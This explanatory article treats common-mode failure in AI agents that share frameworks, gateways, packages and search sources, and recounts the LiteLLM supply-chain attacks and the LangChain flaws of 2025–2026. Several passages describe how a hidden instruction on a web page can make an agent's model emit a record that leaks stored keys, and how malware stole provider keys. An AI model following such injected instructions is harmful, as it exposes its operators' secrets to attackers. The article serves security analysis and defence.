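# Common-mode failure in AI agents from shared frameworks, tools, instructions and retrieval sources

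## What common-mode failure is and what agents share besides a model

Common-mode failure happens when several units fail in the same way because of one shared cause. The term comes from safety engineering, where designers install spare units so that one can fail without harm. A second pressure sensor makes a plant safer, but it doesn't help if both sensors draw on the same pipe and sediment plugs it.

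The same thing can happen to AI agents. An agent is a language model that runs in a loop, where it can call tools, such as a web search or an ordering system, and act on the results. An organisation may have several agents do or check the same work, and may choose models from different companies so that the agents do not repeat each other's mistakes. Those agents still have much in common, because the model is only one part of an agent. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (Pan, Hong and Xie, 2026) describes a maintenance assistant that retrieves an outdated procedure. The model presents it as current, a technician follows it, and no single component appears to have failed. Any other assistant that searches the same archive will find the same procedure, whichever model it runs on.

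### One request from start to finish

Suppose the manager of a chemistry laboratory asks an agent to look up a solvent's hazard classification and order five litres if the lab's storage rules allow it. The request and the storage rules are her own, but almost everything that happens next depends on components that thousands of other agents also use.

The software around the model first puts a system prompt, the standing instructions that precede every conversation or task, in front of her sentence. Developers call this software the scaffold, or the harness. It includes the loop, the prompts, the tool definitions and the rules for what stays in the model's limited input. If the laboratory bought the agent as a product, the other customers probably have the same system prompt. If the laboratory's own programmer wrote it, there is a fair chance he started from somebody's template.

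The scaffold then runs a loop. It sends the text to the model and reads the reply. If the reply asks to use a tool, the scaffold runs the tool, adds the result to the text and sends everything back to the model. The loop ends when a reply contains no tool request. Many developers take this loop from a framework, a reusable library for building scaffolds, such as LangChain. A bug in how a framework reads replies or stores conversations affects every agent that uses the framework, no matter which model wrote the reply.

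Frameworks and most of an agent's other code come as packages, which programmers download from public registries such as PyPI (for Python) and npm (for JavaScript). The packages a program needs are its dependencies. These have dependencies of their own, so one install command can fetch dozens of packages the developer has never heard of. By default, the installer picks the newest compatible version of each. Developers can instead pin a dependency to an exact version, which blocks both malicious new releases and fixes for old flaws until someone changes the version number.

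The request may pass through a gateway on its way to the model. A gateway, such as LiteLLM, is a program that forwards requests from many applications to many model providers and holds the access keys for all of them. It translates each request into the provider's format, so a developer can swap one model for another with very little work. An organisation that wants a variety of models, perhaps to guard against shared errors, therefore has a good reason to send all its traffic through one program.

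The model outputs a tool request to search for the solvent's classification. Many agents connect to external tools and data through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a widely used standard. Developers rarely implement MCP themselves. They usually use existing software development kits and connectors, along with the written descriptions that tell the model what each tool does.

The search returns a web page. Retrieval fetches documents from the web or a knowledge base and adds them to the model's input, where the page and the manager's instructions are both just text. This makes prompt injection possible, in which an agent reads material containing text that the model follows as if it were an instruction. A page can also do harm without prompt injection, for example by giving a false hazard class. In either case, every agent that searches the same index can find the page, and agents with similar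 questions will tend to find it at the same place in the results.

The agent's last step is to place the order. Its settings determine whether it does so immediately or waits for the manager's approval, and which accounts it can access. Many installations use the software's default settings.

Shah, Morovati and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Faults in Agentic AI*, collected 13,602 bug reports and fixes from 40 open-source agent projects and examined 385 faults by hand. Mismatched data formats accounted for 28.0% of the root causes, and dependency drift, meaning changes to a package that a project relies on, accounted for 21.9%. Of the 385 faults, 234 came from frameworks, and a fault in a framework can reach every project built on it. The figures probably undercount model faults, since programmers file a report when code crashes but may not when a model reasons badly. Some of the format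 errors also begin with the model writing malformed data, but a better model would not prevent dependency drift. The study does not show how many working agents each fault reached.

### One cause, not a chain

Engineers do not agree on the exact meaning of the term, and Electropedia, the online vocabulary of the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), has two definitions. Its entry for *common mode failure* (2014) requires failure "in the same manner or mode due to a single event or cause". Its entry for *common mode failures* (2024) requires only the same manner and allows different causes. The IEC defines a related term, common cause failure, by the single cause alone. The stricter 2014 definition is the useful one for agents because it describes many agents failing at once from a single cause and giving matching wrong answers.

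*Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*, a set of reliability lecture slides by Rausand and Lundteigen, divides a shared cause into a root cause and a coupling factor. The root cause is the basic defect, whose correction would prevent the failure. The coupling factor is whatever makes several units susceptible to that defect, such as shared software, procedures or surroundings. If an attacker slips malicious code into a package, the code is the root cause, and the practice of installing that package everywhere automatically is the coupling factor. Inspecting the code addresses the root cause, while using more varied software addresses the coupling factor.

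A cascade works differently. It starts in one agent and spreads because other agents take that agent's output as their input. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025), in *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, a report from the Gradient Institute in Australia, invent a manufacturer whose forecasting agent misreads "10.5K units" on a chart as "105K units". The purchasing agent orders the materials, the planning agent rearranges the factory and the logistics agent books the lorries. Hammond and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, measured a small cascade of their own. They had GPT-3.5 rewrite 100 articles over and over in different styles and asked it the same factual questions after each round. Correct answers fell from about 96% to under 60% by the eighth rewrite. Someone who checks what passes from one agent to the next can stop a cascade.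 The same check does nothing about a common-mode failure, in which the agents need never have exchanged a word. (The two can combine: an agent that has read a false page may put it in a report that other agents read.)

Agents can also fail alike because they run on the same model. Every copy of a model has the same weights, the numbers fixed in training that determine its behaviour, and so has the same blind spots. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj, 2026) reports a preregistered test of this across 18,000 missions, in each of which one agent handed its work to another. When both agents ran on the model mistral-small-24b, both failed on 90.0% of the missions where at least one failed. Giving the second agent a different model significantly reduced the association between their failures. Choosing that different model from another vendor made no significant further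 difference. The handoff may explain some of the 90%, since the second agent worked on what the first had passed along, but the drop after the model was changed suggests that shared weights contributed.

In engineering terms, shared weights are a common cause like any other. They are worth considering separately because replacing one of two identical models still leaves both agents behind the same gateway, reading the same page. The replacement also provides a rough test of where a shared error comes from. If both agents still make the error, the cause is more likely to be something outside the model, although different models may have learned the same falsehood from the same training data.

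Most published accounts of multi-agent risk that discuss sameness focus on shared models. Hammond and colleagues argue that because only well-funded developers can train the leading models, many agents will probably run on a small number of them and inherit the same failure modes, security holes and biases. Their suggested remedies include a greater variety of agents and models, monitoring for correlated behaviour, and gradual release of updates. Reid and colleagues call the problem monoculture collapse and list it as one of six ways a multi-agent system inside one organisation can fail. They define an agent as a model plus its scaffolding, but their account of monoculture focuses on the base model and on the architecture, training data and training methods that even models from different makers share.

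A later article, Gradient Institute's *Scaling Sameness*, adds evidence from a study of more than 350 language models. When two models both got a benchmark question wrong, they gave the same answer about 60% of the time, and the correlation was strongest among the largest and most accurate models. The article recommends that designers vary models, training approaches, prompting strategies and reasoning frameworks. The last two are not part of a model's weights, but the list leaves out gateways, packages and search indexes. The older debate over software monoculture, about the danger of having most computers run the same programs, is more relevant to those.

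### The beta-factor model

Reliability engineers can quantify shared failure with the beta-factor model, a simple method K. N. Fleming introduced in 1975. It assumes that a fraction β of each unit's failures comes from a cause that affects all the units at once, and that the rest occur independently. Rausand and Lundteigen call it perhaps the most common approach across industries, and *Per-State Signatures and Mean Time-to-Failure* (2026) describes it as still the default in standards such as IEC 61508, which covers electronic safety systems.

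Suppose three agents each check whether the solvent order is safe. Each fails with probability 0.01, and the laboratory gets a dangerous delivery if at least two fail. If they fail independently, a given pair fails together with probability 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001. There are three pairs, so the risk is about 0.0003.

Now let β be 0.1. Each agent still fails with probability 0.01, but a tenth of that, 0.001, is a cause that takes down all three together. What remains for each agent alone is 0.009, and the three pairs contribute 3 × 0.009², or about 0.00024. In general, for a failure probability p,

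risk ≈ βp + 3[(1 − β)p]²

which here gives 0.001 + 0.00024, or about 0.0012. That is four times the independent figure, from a change that no test of a single agent could reveal: each of them still fails once in a hundred tasks.

The first term matters most, because no amount of voting removes it. Suppose the laboratory adds two more agents, so that harm occurs only if three of the five fail. If failures were independent, the risk would fall from 0.0003 to about 0.00001. With β at 0.1, it falls only from 0.0012 to 0.0010, and adding more agents would barely reduce it further. Better models face the same limit. If each agent's own failures fell to a tenth, from 0.009 to 0.0009, but the shared cause stayed the same, the three-agent system's risk would fall by only about a fifth. The shared cause would then make up more than half of each agent's failures, so β would rise even though the shared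 cause had become no more likely.

A value such as 0.1 might come from the 37-question checklist in IEC 61508. Rausand and Lundteigen give the resulting range as 0.5% to 5% for the units that process signals and 1% to 10% for sensors and final elements. They also report the complaint that the scores look somewhat arbitrary and are not explained. The checklist is for physical equipment, so its figures do not apply to agents.

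*More Agents, More Reliable?* (Tunctürk, Papadopoulos and colleagues, 2026) applies the model to agents. Three agents read saved pages from the European Chemicals Agency website and returned the hazard statements for each substance. One ran on GPT-5-mini, one on Gemini-2.5-Flash and one on the small open model Qwen2.5-VL-3B, and a program kept the statements that a majority reported. The researchers caution that agents on different models typically still share a prompt template, an evidence source and overlapping training data, so nobody can assume they are independent. Software engineers had already learned this from N-version programming, where separate teams write the same program. In ten runs on each of nine substances, the vote corrected 36 of the 37 individual failures. The other got through because a server error removed the Gemini agent's answer, and the two remaining agents had to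 agree.

Tunctürk and colleagues calculated how the system's failure probability would change if the agents shared more of their failures. With a voting program that never fails, their upper estimate rose only from 6.1% to 7.1% as the shared fraction went from zero to one. But the test could hardly have produced a large effect, because they defined the shared part as a fraction of the best agent's failures, and that agent, GPT-5-mini, did not fail once in 90 runs. All three agents also read a correct page, since the agency's own record served as the right answer. A corrupted page would have reached all three, and Tunctürk and colleagues note that copies of the last agent in a line cannot mask an error they all receive from upstream. The agents also share the voting program. If it failed on 5% of tasks, the vote would lose most of its advantage over the middle agent.

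The β model assumes that a shared cause always disables every unit, but two of three agents may use one search index and the third another. The structural cut, which counts the upstream faults that would be enough to cause a wrong approval, handles this partial overlap better. The β model also treats shared failures as a steady proportion of all failures, which suits corrosion better than sabotage. A package may cause no trouble for years and then, on the day an attacker publishes a malicious version, reach every machine that updates. Shared text also causes shared failures less reliably than shared code, because malicious code runs whichever model an agent uses, while a false page misleads only agents whose models treat it as true. For agents, the formula is therefore more useful for showing how quickly a small shared fraction comes to dominate than for forecasting.

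### Why the failure looks like agreement

People notice errors by comparing answers. If two agents' errors have separate causes, their answers will usually differ, and the discrepancy prompts somebody to check. Agents that have read the same false hazard class give the same wrong answer, so there is no discrepancy to notice. Gradient Institute writes of shared models that "systemic failure presents as successful corroboration", and this is just as true when agents share a page.

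In the three-agent example, all three are wrong at once on about one task in a million if failures are independent, and on one in a thousand if β is 0.1. In both cases all three are right about 97% of the time, so unanimity is normal and doesn't look suspicious. A manager who assumes independence will underestimate the chance that a unanimous answer is wrong by a factor of about a thousand. She may well save her attention for split votes, where errors from a shared cause are least likely to appear.

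Adding another agent does little to help if it relies on the same sources. Pan and colleagues point out that a stage that adds no new information relevant to the decision only reprocesses shared evidence. Gradient Institute recommends treating unanimous agreement as a possible warning sign, especially in ambiguous or novel situations. That is sensible, but a manager can't tell from the answers alone whether unanimous agents are right or share an error. She needs either tasks with known answers, which reveal joint failures, or provenance records, which show where a document, message or software package came from. These records can show, for example, that three approvals rest on one web page.

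Even then she sees only her own laboratory. If the same page has misled agents in a hundred other laboratories, each one has a few orderly logs in which every agent agreed, and only someone who can compare the logs from different laboratories will see the pattern.

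## LiteLLM: a gateway library compromised twice in 2026

LiteLLM is an open-source gateway written in Python. A developer can import it as a library inside one program, or run it as a proxy, a separate server that handles all of an organisation's AI traffic.

The proxy needs a key for every provider the organisation uses. Each key is a secret code that the provider uses to identify whom to bill. Administrators also use the proxy to control who may use which models and to track spending, according to ITPro's *LiteLLM flaws allow full admin control and API-key theft*. Having everything in one place is convenient for administrators, but it also lets an attacker who compromises the proxy take the keys to all those models without breaking into OpenAI, Anthropic or Google.

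LiteLLM is downloaded 97 million times a month, according to ITPro. The number of organisations using it must be far smaller, since automated build systems often download a package again each time they assemble a program. Cybernews' *Hackers could steal OpenAI, Anthropic keys through LiteLLM bugs* reports a warning from researchers at the security company Check Point that many other AI platforms have LiteLLM built in, so some organisations may be running it without knowing.

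### March: a stolen publishing password

The first attack began in a different program, Trivy, which Aqua Security makes to scan software for known weaknesses. Many projects run it automatically whenever they build a new version. BoostSecurity's *TeamPCP Compromises LiteLLM* (2026) describes how the hacking group TeamPCP used one of Aqua's service accounts to publish a malicious version of Trivy on 19 March. The group also attached malicious code to 75 of the 76 version labels of Trivy's add-on for GitHub, where most open-source projects keep their code.

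LiteLLM's build system ran Trivy too. In *Security Townhall Updates*, LiteLLM's chief executive and chief technology officer gave the company's explanation of what followed (Dholakia and Jaff, 2026). Nobody had pinned Trivy's version, so the build system fetched the malicious one. Every build step, from testing to publishing, ran in one shared environment, where any program could read the passwords for publishing to PyPI and the Docker registries. The malicious scanner read those passwords, so the attackers could publish software under LiteLLM's name.

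At 10:39 UTC on 24 March, the attackers uploaded LiteLLM 1.82.7 directly to PyPI, and 1.82.8 soon afterwards. The Decoder's *Popular AI proxy LiteLLM got hacked with malware* (2026) notes that neither version had a matching release in the project's GitHub repository. Installers do not check for one, so the attackers did not have to change LiteLLM's source code. Both versions searched the machine for cloud credentials, database passwords and other secrets, encrypted what they found, and sent it to an internet address that resembled one of LiteLLM's own.

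The two versions differed in when the malicious code ran. In 1.82.7, it was in the proxy server file and ran when a program loaded that file, according to ITPro's *LiteLLM PyPI compromise*. Version 1.82.8 added a second file, named litellm_init.pth. Python reads the .pth files in its package folder every time it starts, and executes any line in them that begins with the word "import". The malware therefore ran whenever anyone started a Python program in that environment, even if a framework had installed LiteLLM as a dependency and never called it.

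A bug in the malware exposed the attack. Callum McMahon of FutureSearch was testing a plugin for the code editor Cursor when his machine ran out of memory and stopped responding. The plugin, not McMahon, had installed LiteLLM, according to the blog post *Anatomy of a supply chain attack* (2026). The malware kept launching copies of itself, apparently because each copy was a new Python process and so read the startup file again. Trend Micro's *Your AI stack just handed over your root keys* attributes the discovery to luck and suggests that a better programmer would have gone on stealing unnoticed.

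Sources disagree about how long the packages were available. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) says that PyPI quarantined them after about 40 minutes. Snyk's *How a Poisoned Security Scanner Became the Key to Backdooring LiteLLM* (2026) puts the quarantine at about 13:38 UTC, three hours after the first upload. LiteLLM told everyone who had installed or upgraded the package between 10:39 and 16:00 to check their machines. SOCRadar (2026), a security vendor, estimates that 40 minutes meant hundreds of thousands of automated installs. But ITPro's March figure of 95 million downloads a month averages about 88,000 every 40 minutes, including downloads of older, harmless versions. SOCRadar's estimate is plausible only if the packages were available for much longer.

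The attack did not affect people who ran LiteLLM's official Docker image, a ready-made bundle of the program and everything it needs. LiteLLM pinned the image's dependencies and did not use the PyPI packages that the attackers had replaced. Developers could get the malware if they built their own image that day and installed LiteLLM without specifying a version number, or if they used a framework that did the same. The coupling factor was the habit of taking the newest version, so one laboratory could be infected while another running the same gateway was not.

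### What a count of domains can show

Help Net Security's *LiteLLM hit by second supply chain attack this year* (2026) reports that in August the security company Hudson Rock analysed a 153-gigabyte archive of data stolen in the March attack and linked it to 2,488 corporate domains, including those of Samsung, Cisco, Salesforce and Amazon's cloud business AWS. Another company, CloudSEK, put the number of exposed organisations at close to 2,500.

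A link to a company's domain suggests only that somebody's machine held a secret or file connected with that company. The machine may have belonged to a contractor or customer, and a name such as AWS could easily appear in the files of firms that merely rent its servers. The count does not show whether anybody used the secrets or how many of the machines ran agents. It could also be too low, since it covers only what was in the archive. CloudSEK's similar figure adds little evidence if both companies worked from the same stolen files.

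The archive does show how long the damage from a short exposure can last. Removing a package from PyPI does not disable keys that have already been stolen. The Ukrainian outlet 24 Канал's *Понад 2500 жертв і терабайти таємниць* (2026) quotes the security researcher Kevin Beaumont as saying that some of the stolen keys still worked almost five months after the attack, although affected organisations had announced that they had replaced theirs.

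This was a common-mode failure because agents running on quite different models lost their secrets at the same time and for the same reason. But the malware was built to steal, and the accounts of it do not describe agents giving wrong answers, so an operator who compared the agents' work that afternoon would have seen no reason to worry.

### October: a release from the project's own pipeline

LiteLLM tightened its release process after March. On 21 October an attacker used that process to publish a malicious version, 1.107.0.

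The company's first explanation was partly wrong. On the day of the attack, it believed that an intruder had got into an internal LiteLLM proxy and found engineers' GitHub tokens in the logs, where Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had left them. A token lets a program act on GitHub as its owner. Two days later, LiteLLM (2026) warned that some of its earlier updates were inaccurate or incomplete and replaced them with a root-cause analysis. Some press reports contain only the first explanation.

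According to the corrected account quoted in The Vanguard USA's *How one unrevoked key let attackers poison LiteLLM* (2026), somebody committed a configuration file to a public repository on 27 May. The file contained the master key to a deployment of the LiteLLM Agent Platform, an experimental product. The team noticed the mistake and marked the exposed keys for revocation, but nobody revoked the master key. On 10 October the attacker used it to enter the platform.

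The platform was meant to propose code changes on GitHub, which requires few permissions, but LiteLLM had given it a token that belonged to the owner of the company's GitHub organisation. The attacker extracted the token and gained owner-level access to every LiteLLM repository. The attacker then added automated jobs that collected secrets, and so obtained similar tokens belonging to two engineers with maintainer rights.

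The attacker still had to publish a release. Since March, only an account tied to a particular laptop in the office had been able to do that. At the start of that week, LiteLLM had relaxed the rule so that two engineers could ship bug fixes to customers every day, according to *LiteLLM*, an article in the German trade magazine IT-Administrator. One engineer could now start a release and another approve it. The attacker used one stolen token to start the release and a second to approve it.

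Two-person approval is a form of redundancy, and it works only if an attacker has to compromise each person separately. Here the owner's token gave access to the engineers' tokens, so one unrevoked token was enough to supply both approvals, and the release record would have shown that two people agreed.

The attacker used the owner's token to switch off the protections on the code and change the release instructions, so that the pipeline took its source from a malicious copy of the project. The copy was at Berri-AI/litellm, while the real repository is BerriAI/litellm, without the hyphen. The official source code for 1.107.0 on GitHub stayed clean, so a reviewer would not have found the malware there.

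Mandava, Govindarajan and colleagues (2026) analysed the malicious package for Microsoft in *Inside the LiteLLM 1.107.0 supply chain compromise*. As in March, the package used Python's startup files, but this time there were three. TecnoAndroid's *LiteLLM compromesso* (2026) warns that running Python's own installer to inspect a suspect machine was enough to set off the malware. The malware looked for cloud credentials and the login files of Claude, Codex, Gemini and Cursor, and tried to read the provider keys in the proxy's database. The analysts caution that the attempt to read the keys shows what the attacker wanted, but does not prove that it succeeded against any particular proxy.

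Several security companies noticed the release within six minutes, which suggests that Trend Micro was too pessimistic about what would happen without a bug. Even so, the package stayed on PyPI for about an hour and three-quarters. The official Docker images were also compromised this time, because the same pipeline had built them. For about two and a half hours, anyone who pulled the "latest" or "main-stable" tag got the malicious version. Enterprise customers on LiteLLM's private release and people who had pinned an earlier version were not affected.

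The cloud security company Wiz reported about 49,000 downloads of LiteLLM 1.107.0 before PyPI quarantined it. TecnoAndroid puts LiteLLM's normal traffic at 92 million downloads a month, or about 215,000 in the 101 minutes that Wiz counts. On those figures, a little under a quarter of the downloads in that period were of the malicious version. The estimate is crude, since traffic varies through the day and mirrors and security scanners account for some downloads, but it suggests that most installations do not take the newest version.

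About four and a half hours after the data left the victims' machines, Wiz saw someone testing which AI models the stolen AWS credentials could access. Criminals use such access to run models at the victim's expense, a practice known as LLMjacking.

### What the signature proved

LiteLLM began signing its Docker images after the March attack. A digital signature lets anyone check that a particular key-holder signed a file and that nobody has altered it since. Dholakia and Jaff wanted users to be able to confirm that a release came from LiteLLM, even if a thief had stolen a registry password or swapped a file after publication. They also planned to run tests, scans and publishing in separate environments, and to replace long-lived publishing passwords with credentials that expire.

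These were sensible responses to the March compromise, when the attackers had only a password. In October the attacker controlled the release pipeline, which fetched the source it was told to fetch, built it, signed the result and published it with valid credentials. The genuine signature proved that LiteLLM's pipeline had produced the file, but not that the file was safe.

Checking the image's provenance might have done better. Help Net Security, citing the security company Socket, reports that the Docker image's build records gave the hyphenated repository as the source. A program that accepted only images built from exactly BerriAI/litellm would have rejected this one, though a person reading the record could easily have missed the hyphen. Even an exact comparison is no guarantee, because an attacker with this much control might have found a way to falsify the record.

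LiteLLM replaced its signing key on 23 October and began revoking or replacing the tokens in its internal systems. In November it moved to keyless signing, in which the pipeline obtains a short-lived certificate for each release, so there is no permanent key to steal. This would not by itself have stopped the October attack, because an attacker who controls the pipeline can also make it request a certificate. Revoking a leaked key on the day somebody notices it and not giving an experimental service the owner's token are more relevant fixes.

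### A flaw in versions that had passed the audit

LiteLLM's proxy also had a vulnerability caused by an ordinary programming error rather than a malicious release. It is listed as CVE-2026-42208 in the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities, and every copy of versions 1.81.16 to 1.83.6 contained it. When a request arrives, the proxy looks up the sender's key in its database. In those versions, a stranger without a valid key could instead send text that the database might treat as part of a command, an attack called SQL injection.

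Dholakia and Jaffer explain in *Security Update* that a researcher reported the flaw through LiteLLM's bug bounty programme, and that the company released a fix in version 1.83.7 before it published a warning. They say the practical effect depended on how each organisation had set up its proxy and whether outsiders could reach it. They advised operators with reachable proxies to search their database history for suspicious queries. The database also holds the proxy's provider keys, so an intruder who could read it might have obtained much the same data as the malware, without waiting for anyone to install anything.

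After the first attack in March, LiteLLM told users to pin version 1.82.6 or earlier and published a list of 20 PyPI releases it had checked for malicious code. Eight of those releases contained the SQL flaw, as did 1.83.0, the clean version it released on 30 March. The audit had looked for signs of the attackers' code, and the releases contained none. But an operator who pinned one of the affected versions and never upgraded was still exposed to the SQL flaw. This conflict between pinning and patching affects many other packages too.

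Check Point later found a flaw that let any user of a gateway redirect its requests to their own server and capture the provider keys. LiteLLM also had to patch a command-injection flaw that it shared with other software built on MCP's development kit. When an open-source project publishes a fix, anyone can compare the old code with the new and work out what was wrong. LiteLLM (2026) argues that AI agents have made this much easier for attackers, who can now use the patch to attack users before they upgrade.

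LiteLLM's response, announced after the October attack, is a private registry. For the most severe flaws, it intends to distribute the fix there first, give organisations time to install it, and only then publish the patch and the warning. This shortens the period in which attackers know about a flaw that the registry's users have not yet fixed. Everyone else will unknowingly run the vulnerable version in the meantime, and will be worse off if an attacker finds the flaw independently or obtains the private fix. The registry will also give attackers another way to distribute a malicious release if LiteLLM protects it no better than it protected the public one.

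### July: a fault without an attacker

In early July LiteLLM released two versions, 1.91.0 and 1.91.1, that made some customers' agents much more expensive without affecting their answers. The fault concerned prompt caching. An agent resends the whole conversation to the model at every step, most of it unchanged. Anthropic's models can store the processed beginning of a prompt and reuse it at a much lower price, as long as the new prompt starts with exactly the same text. If one word near the top changes, the model has to process everything after it again.

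Claude Code had begun placing system messages, which carry instructions from the software rather than the user, in the middle of conversations. A change to LiteLLM moved all of them into the separate system field at the start of the request. The change affected requests to Anthropic's models through the Invoke interface of Bedrock, Amazon's service for running AI models. The model still received the instructions, but the beginning of the prompt now changed from one step to the next, so most of the cache became useless.

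LiteLLM found that the share of cache hits in active sessions had fallen from about 90% to between 25% and 45% for the customers who reported the problem. Their teams were spending two to three times as much per day for the same work. If reused text costs a tenth of the normal price, an agent's input at 90% hits costs 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1, or 19% of the full price. It costs about 60% at 45% hits and about 78% at 25%, so input becomes three to four times as expensive. The agent's output costs the same either way, so a total increase of two to three times is about what one would expect.

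Throughout this period the proxy returned status code 200, the standard signal that a request has succeeded, along with a correct answer. A second agent checking the first would have agreed with it, and rightly. Only the cache statistics and the bill revealed the fault, which lasted from 4 to 10 July. LiteLLM had repaired several of its noisier faults much faster. In February, for example, one change made every request to a certain type of embedding service fail, and the company fixed it in about three hours. (Noise did not always help. Another February fault broke connections to model providers and took six days to fix.)

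LiteLLM blamed a poorly documented change in how Claude Code and newer Claude models used system messages, but accepted that customers run a gateway so they don't have to follow such changes themselves. It fixed the fault in version 1.91.2 and added tests that fail on the old code. An organisation that had pinned 1.91.0 or 1.91.1 would have kept paying the higher bills until it updated the pin.

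## LangChain: flaws present in every installation until patched

The malicious LiteLLM releases affected only people who installed them while they were available. A latent flaw is a mistake in the genuine code, so every copy of an affected version contains it until that copy is patched.

LangChain has had several latent flaws. In December 2025 it disclosed one in langchain-core, a package that both LangChain and LangGraph, its companion for more complicated workflows, depend on. The flaw, CVE-2025-68664 (nicknamed LangGrinch), could let attackers steal access keys. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-373* (2026), an entry in a public database of software flaws, lists more than 200 affected releases, from 0.0.1 to 0.3.80. The newer 1.x series had the flaw too, up to version 1.2.4.

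### A reserved label

A running program keeps a conversation in memory as objects, such as a message with its sender, text and some extra fields. To save a message or send it to another program, the software converts the object into text, which programmers call serialization. Deserialization rebuilds the object from the text. LangChain uses a reserved label, "lc", to distinguish its own objects from ordinary data during deserialization. When langchain-core loads a record with that label, it treats the record as a LangChain object.

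This is safe only if outside data can't contain the label. The usual precaution is escaping, which means wrapping any outside data that contains the reserved label before saving it, so that it loads as plain data. GitHub's *GHSA-C67J-W6G6-Q2CM* (2025), the official advisory, reports that the two saving functions in langchain-core did not do this. A developer could easily have thought the arrangement was safe, because the program was loading only data it had saved itself.

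Cyata (2025), the security company whose researcher found the flaw, says it went unnoticed for two and a half years. He had been studying the loading code, where such problems are expected, but the fault was a step missing from the saving code, and omissions are hard to see.

Text from a model could reach this code during ordinary use. Suppose the chemistry laboratory's agent reads a supplier's page that contains a hidden instruction. If the model follows it, the reply may include a record with the "lc" label, marked as a stored secret. GitHub lists the reply's fields for extra information, which are separate from its main text, as the most common route for an attack. The framework saves the reply to stream it to the user or add it to the conversation history. When it reloads the reply, it finds the label and looks up the secret named in the record. Programs often keep their access keys in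 environment variables, which are settings outside the code, and LangChain looked there by default until the December patch.

The attacker still has to get the key out. If the agent puts the loaded record back into the conversation, the key may appear in a reply. Cyata also found a method that works without the attacker seeing a reply. One of the objects LangChain would rebuild sends a request to a web address as soon as it is created, and the attacker could choose the address and include the key in the request. Cyata suspected that the flaw might also let an attacker run arbitrary code directly, but had not confirmed a way to do it.

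### Why changing the model does not remove the flaw

LangChain saves and loads a reply the same way whichever model wrote it. Developers want this from the framework, whose core tools are model-agnostic (Paganini, *LangChain core vulnerability allows prompt injection and data exposure*, 2025). A model that better resists prompt injection reduces the risk from the supplier's page, but it doesn't help if the attacker can put the labelled record into the application directly, for example in the metadata that accompanies a user's request.

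Using several models can even make the theft more likely. Suppose three agents on different models read the same page, and each model follows the hidden instruction one time in twenty. If those failures are independent, the chance that at least one agent gives up a key is 1 − 0.95³, or about 14%, compared with 5% for a single agent. The agents might still vote for the right answer about the solvent, but the key would already be stolen.

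Cyata reports that LangChain's JavaScript version had a closely related flaw because it used the same kind of label. An organisation that ran one agent in Python and another in JavaScript would have had different code with the same design mistake.

However, the flaw did not make every installation exploitable. GitHub lists 12 uses of LangChain that exposed an application, including the older of two ways to stream events but not the newer one. A program that never saved and reloaded outside data was not at risk. Cyata still advised everyone to update, because a quick review of a complicated program could easily miss one of the 12 uses.

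### Files and conversations

In March 2026, Tokarev, a researcher at the security company Cyera, described this flaw and two others in *LangDrained*. Tokarev (2026) points out that all three were familiar types of programming error that required no knowledge of how language models work.

One was a path traversal flaw, which lets an attacker read files outside the folder a program is supposed to use. LangChain lets developers keep prompt templates in files, and a template can name another file that contains examples. The loading functions opened any file on the server that a template named, provided it had one of a few common extensions such as .txt or .json. Organisations often store passwords and cloud credentials in such files. An application was at risk if it accepted templates from outsiders, as a website for sharing prompts might. It is unclear how many applications did, because Tokarev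 calls the functions documented and public, while GitHub's *GHSA-QH6H-P6C9-FF54* (2026) calls them undocumented and obsolete.

The other was an SQL injection flaw in LangGraph, which can save an agent's conversation and progress in a database after each step. People can search these records by field, for example to find a particular user's conversations. When the database was SQLite, LangGraph handled the search value safely but copied the field name straight into the database command, so anyone who could choose the field name could retrieve everybody's conversations. OSV's *GHSA-9rwj-6rc7-p77c* (2025) says the flaw endangered only organisations that ran their own server and let untrusted users choose field names. It adds that such users may already have had permission to search the database.

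According to Tokarev, LangChain received reports of all three flaws on 3 December 2025. It fixed the LangGraph flaw in six days and the serialization flaw in 20, but took 113 days to fix the path traversal flaw. In that time users could not protect themselves by updating, and most had no way of knowing they needed protection.

### One patch after another

The December patch added the missing escaping. It also stopped LangChain from looking up secrets in environment variables by default and restricted which objects it would rebuild. GitHub says most users did not have to change their code, but warns that the new defaults could break some programs.

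In May 2026 LangChain disclosed another flaw in the same part of the framework, and installations that had not been updated since the December patch were still vulnerable. According to GitLab's *CVE-2026-44843* (2026), some older code still allowed LangChain to rebuild a much wider range of its own objects than necessary. Safety's *PyPI* (2026) lists three affected features, all of which had been on the December list. According to DepScope, the update also closed a way around the new escaping, and applications that first reduce a user's input to plain text were unlikely to be exposed.

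The path traversal fix for the current series came out in March, in version 1.2.22. Release notes reproduced by PulseAugur show that users of the older 0.3 series had to wait for version 0.3.86, although the flaw was already public. In June, *CVE-2026-55443* (2026), from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, INCIBE, described more path flaws in LangChain's file search and loading code. A user who wanted to avoid published flaws therefore had to update in December, March, May and June.

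### What download counts measure

The Hacker News (2026) reported more than 52 million downloads of LangChain, 23 million of langchain-core and 9 million of LangGraph in one week of March 2026. The packages are popular, but download counts don't measure how many agents use them. Repeated downloads by build systems inflate the count, as they do for LiteLLM, but the count can also be too low, because a company may download a package once and run it in a Docker image on a thousand servers.

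The download figures are also hard to reconcile. LangChain requires langchain-core, so the core package should have at least as many downloads, but its reported count is less than half of LangChain's. Build systems may have reused stored copies of langchain-core, or one of the figures may be wrong. Cyata reported a total of about 847 million downloads in late December 2025, and a rate of about 98 million a month. Tokarev gave the same total for March 2026, when at that rate it should have been a few hundred million higher.

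Even an accurate count of installations would overstate the number at risk from LangGrinch, because an attacker needs an affected version that uses one of the 12 features, a way to get labelled data into it, and a secret worth taking. Tokarev cites an estimate by the security company Wiz that LiteLLM is present in 36% of cloud environments. That is a better measure than downloads because it counts places where the software is installed, but it doesn't show how they use it. Microsoft published searches that its customers can run to find vulnerable copies of LangChain on their machines, but did not publish the number found.

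### Patching and attacks

Cyata, Tokarev and Microsoft do not say how quickly LangChain users installed the fixes, and none reports an attack that used the flaws. MITRE's *CVE-2025-67644* (2025), the catalogue record for the LangGraph flaw, lists exploitation as "none", but that assessment was made a day or so after disclosure. A theft through the serialization flaw could also be hard to notice, because the framework would be saving and loading data as usual. Microsoft suggests looking for LangChain programs that read secrets or make unexpected network connections just after an exchange with a model.

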